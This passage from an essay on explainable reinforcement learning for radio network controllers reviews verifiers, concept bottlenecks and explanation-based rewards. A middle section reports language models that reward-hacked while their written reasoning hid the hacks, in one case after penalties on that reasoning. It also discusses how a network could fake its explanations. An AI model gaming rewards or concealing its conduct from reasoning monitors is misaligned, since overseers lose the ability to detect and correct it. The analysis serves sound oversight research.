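A separate surrogate could catch mistakes that the controller and its explanations share. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a tree-based verifier beside the three-service controller. The verifier uses a user's bitrate, packets and queue to predict which of the three services the user belongs to. The predictions can be checked because the user's actual service is already known. The idea is that each service should show a characteristic pattern, so errors may indicate that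 traffic has drifted or that the controller has begun to behave differently.

The verifier was right 91 per cent of the time for the version of the controller that favours low delay and 82 per cent for the version that favours high-speed data. Soundrarajan and colleagues had few records of the second version, so they used a generative model to produce more, and the 82 per cent figure depends partly on this artificial data.

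The test gives little support for their conclusion that the controller's operation is robust, because the verifier only checks whether the pattern is familiar and doesn't assess whether the allocation is good. The services differ in their traffic whatever the controller does, since a high-speed user receives about 90 times as much data as a sensor in the original test traffic. If the controller always starved the low-delay service, the long queues would make its users even easier to recognise.

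False alarms would also be frequent. If the verifier examined one user at each of the 14,400 decisions in an hour, 91 per cent accuracy would mean about 1,300 incorrect guesses even when nothing was wrong. Soundrarajan and colleagues say that their method checks consistency but offers no formal guarantee, and that trees may oversimplify. But they also suggest withdrawing or replacing a model that fails verification, and this verifier is too unreliable to justify that.

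### Removing a shortcut from Pong

A person had a clearer role in an experiment with the video game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots that must base their decisions on readable concepts. The software first identifies the objects on the screen, then computes relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. The part that chooses actions receives only these quantities.

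The concepts showed that agents were taking a shortcut by relying on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle indicates roughly where the ball is. The shortcut fails when the opponent behaves differently. The researchers removed the opponent's paddle from the list of concepts and retrained the agent, which forced it to use the ball.

All three approaches contributed to this repair. The readable concepts showed what was wrong, and deleting one specified the correction exactly. The trained agent then applied the correction at full speed, without a person watching. The concepts fed the actual policy rather than a surrogate that might have relied on different inputs, so the repair avoided a common source of error. The researchers could also test the diagnosis independently by changing the opponent's behavior.

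Pong is familiar enough that people could tell it was safe to delete the opponent's paddle, which a player doesn't need to see to return the ball. The choice would be harder for an engineer who found that the three-service controller relied on sensor traffic when it allocated low-delay blocks. That dependence could be an accidental correlation, or it could be necessary because the services share the same 50 blocks.

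People can also give explanations to the agent. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes EXPAND, a method in which a trainer rates an action as good or bad and marks the parts of the screen that matter. The software makes copies of the screen with the unmarked parts altered, and trains the network to respond to them as it did to the original. In a taxi game and four Atari games, agents learned more efficiently this way than from ratings alone.

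This could help with corrections that fit more than one rule, such as extra blocks for a service that has a long queue and is sending many packets. If the operator marked the queue, the software could vary the packet count and teach the network to ignore it. But if the packet count did matter, every altered copy would repeat the operator's mistake, and the network would learn it more thoroughly than from one bad rating.

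### Paying an agent for good explanations

Guo and colleagues suggest going further and basing part of an agent's reward on its explanations. *Toward Explainable Reasoning in 6G* (Rezazadeh, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes a working example called TANGO, which allocates radio blocks in a test network. TANGO represents the state of the network as a graph, and an explainer estimates which nodes and connections mattered to a decision and how certain these estimates are. Written rules turn the estimates into part of the reward, so the agent loses reward for decisions that rest on unimportant or uncertain connections. TANGO chose the best allocation with 96.39 per cent accuracy, 1.22 times that of a similar agent without this system, and it learned faster.

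These results show that explanations can be a useful training signal, but good allocations do not prove that the explanations remained true. The main objection to rewards based on explanations is that an agent can earn them either by making decisions for better reasons or by keeping its old reasons and producing better-looking explanations. Training reinforces whichever raises the reward more easily.

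Google encountered the second outcome by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, also applied to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A reward hack is a way to score well without really doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

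| During the run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been roughly 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, making silent hacks about four times as common.

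The penalty probably caused the change in wording. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

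Explanations can become misleading even when nobody penalises their wording. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training language models on tasks they could cheat at. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, models learned to cheat but wrote reasoning that described solving the problem properly. Removing direct rewards for good explanations is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations will be true.

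The comparison with a network controller has limits. A language model can change its written reasoning without changing its answer, whereas an attribution is calculated from the neural network that makes the decision, so it is harder to fake. But the neural network could learn to respond to the queue in the impossible states that SHAP uses, which would make its explanation look better, while continuing to respond to packets in real states. Ordinary training could produce this deception without anyone designing it if the explanation earned reward.

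EXPAND is less exposed to this problem because it changes the irrelevant parts of the screen and trains the network to respond in the same way, rather than rewarding the agent for naming the relevant part. This is closer to testing whether the agent relies on that part. The network could still behave differently on altered and real screens, so an engineer would have to check it on changes it did not see in training. For the same reason, an engineer who does use explanations in the reward should reserve at least one method of checking them that is not used in training.

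### Where the weaknesses go

The clearest benefit of combining the three approaches is removing the need for a person to judge each action in time. SymbXRL enforced its ban for hundreds of steps without anyone approving them, and SIA's checks fit easily into a 250-millisecond cycle. But a shield with a handwritten rule would also remove that need. The advantage of adding explanations must be that they help people write better rules, which the SymbXRL and SIA experiments did not test with operators.

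Combining the three approaches moves human work to an earlier stage. Someone has to choose the categories, check the explanation, write the rule and decide when it no longer applies. This is usually an improvement, because people have more time for these tasks than for single actions. But it does not settle disagreements about priorities. The software enforces the preference of whoever wrote the rule and does not show that anyone disagreed.

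Combining the approaches also changes where oversimplification causes problems. A rule that steers the network does not have to reproduce the whole policy, so it can be short without misdescribing everything else the network does. But it can draw only the distinctions its vocabulary allows. A rule about the top quarter applies equally to a moderate queue and an emergency, and this now affects what the network does as well as how an operator understands it. DeRAN's formulas have the same problem, and their limited concepts reduced reward even before any operator had written a rule.

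Errors compound when one part of the system relies on another without checking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation correctly identifies a fault 90 per cent of the time, that an operator writes the right rule for 90 per cent of those faults, and that 90 per cent of those rules still work when the traffic changes. Only about 73 of every 100 corrections succeed. If a separate test on changed traffic catches four fifths of the failures, about 5 bad rules per 100 corrections get through.

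That improvement depends on a separate test. A surrogate that learned from the same records as the explanation will often share its mistakes, and so will a replacement from the same graph. Agreement between them can give the operator more confidence in a wrong rule. Delfosse and colleagues had better evidence because they could change the opponent and see what the agent did. Before using a rule about queues in the live network, an engineer could do the same for the three-service controller by generating traffic in which long queues and high packet counts no longer occur together.
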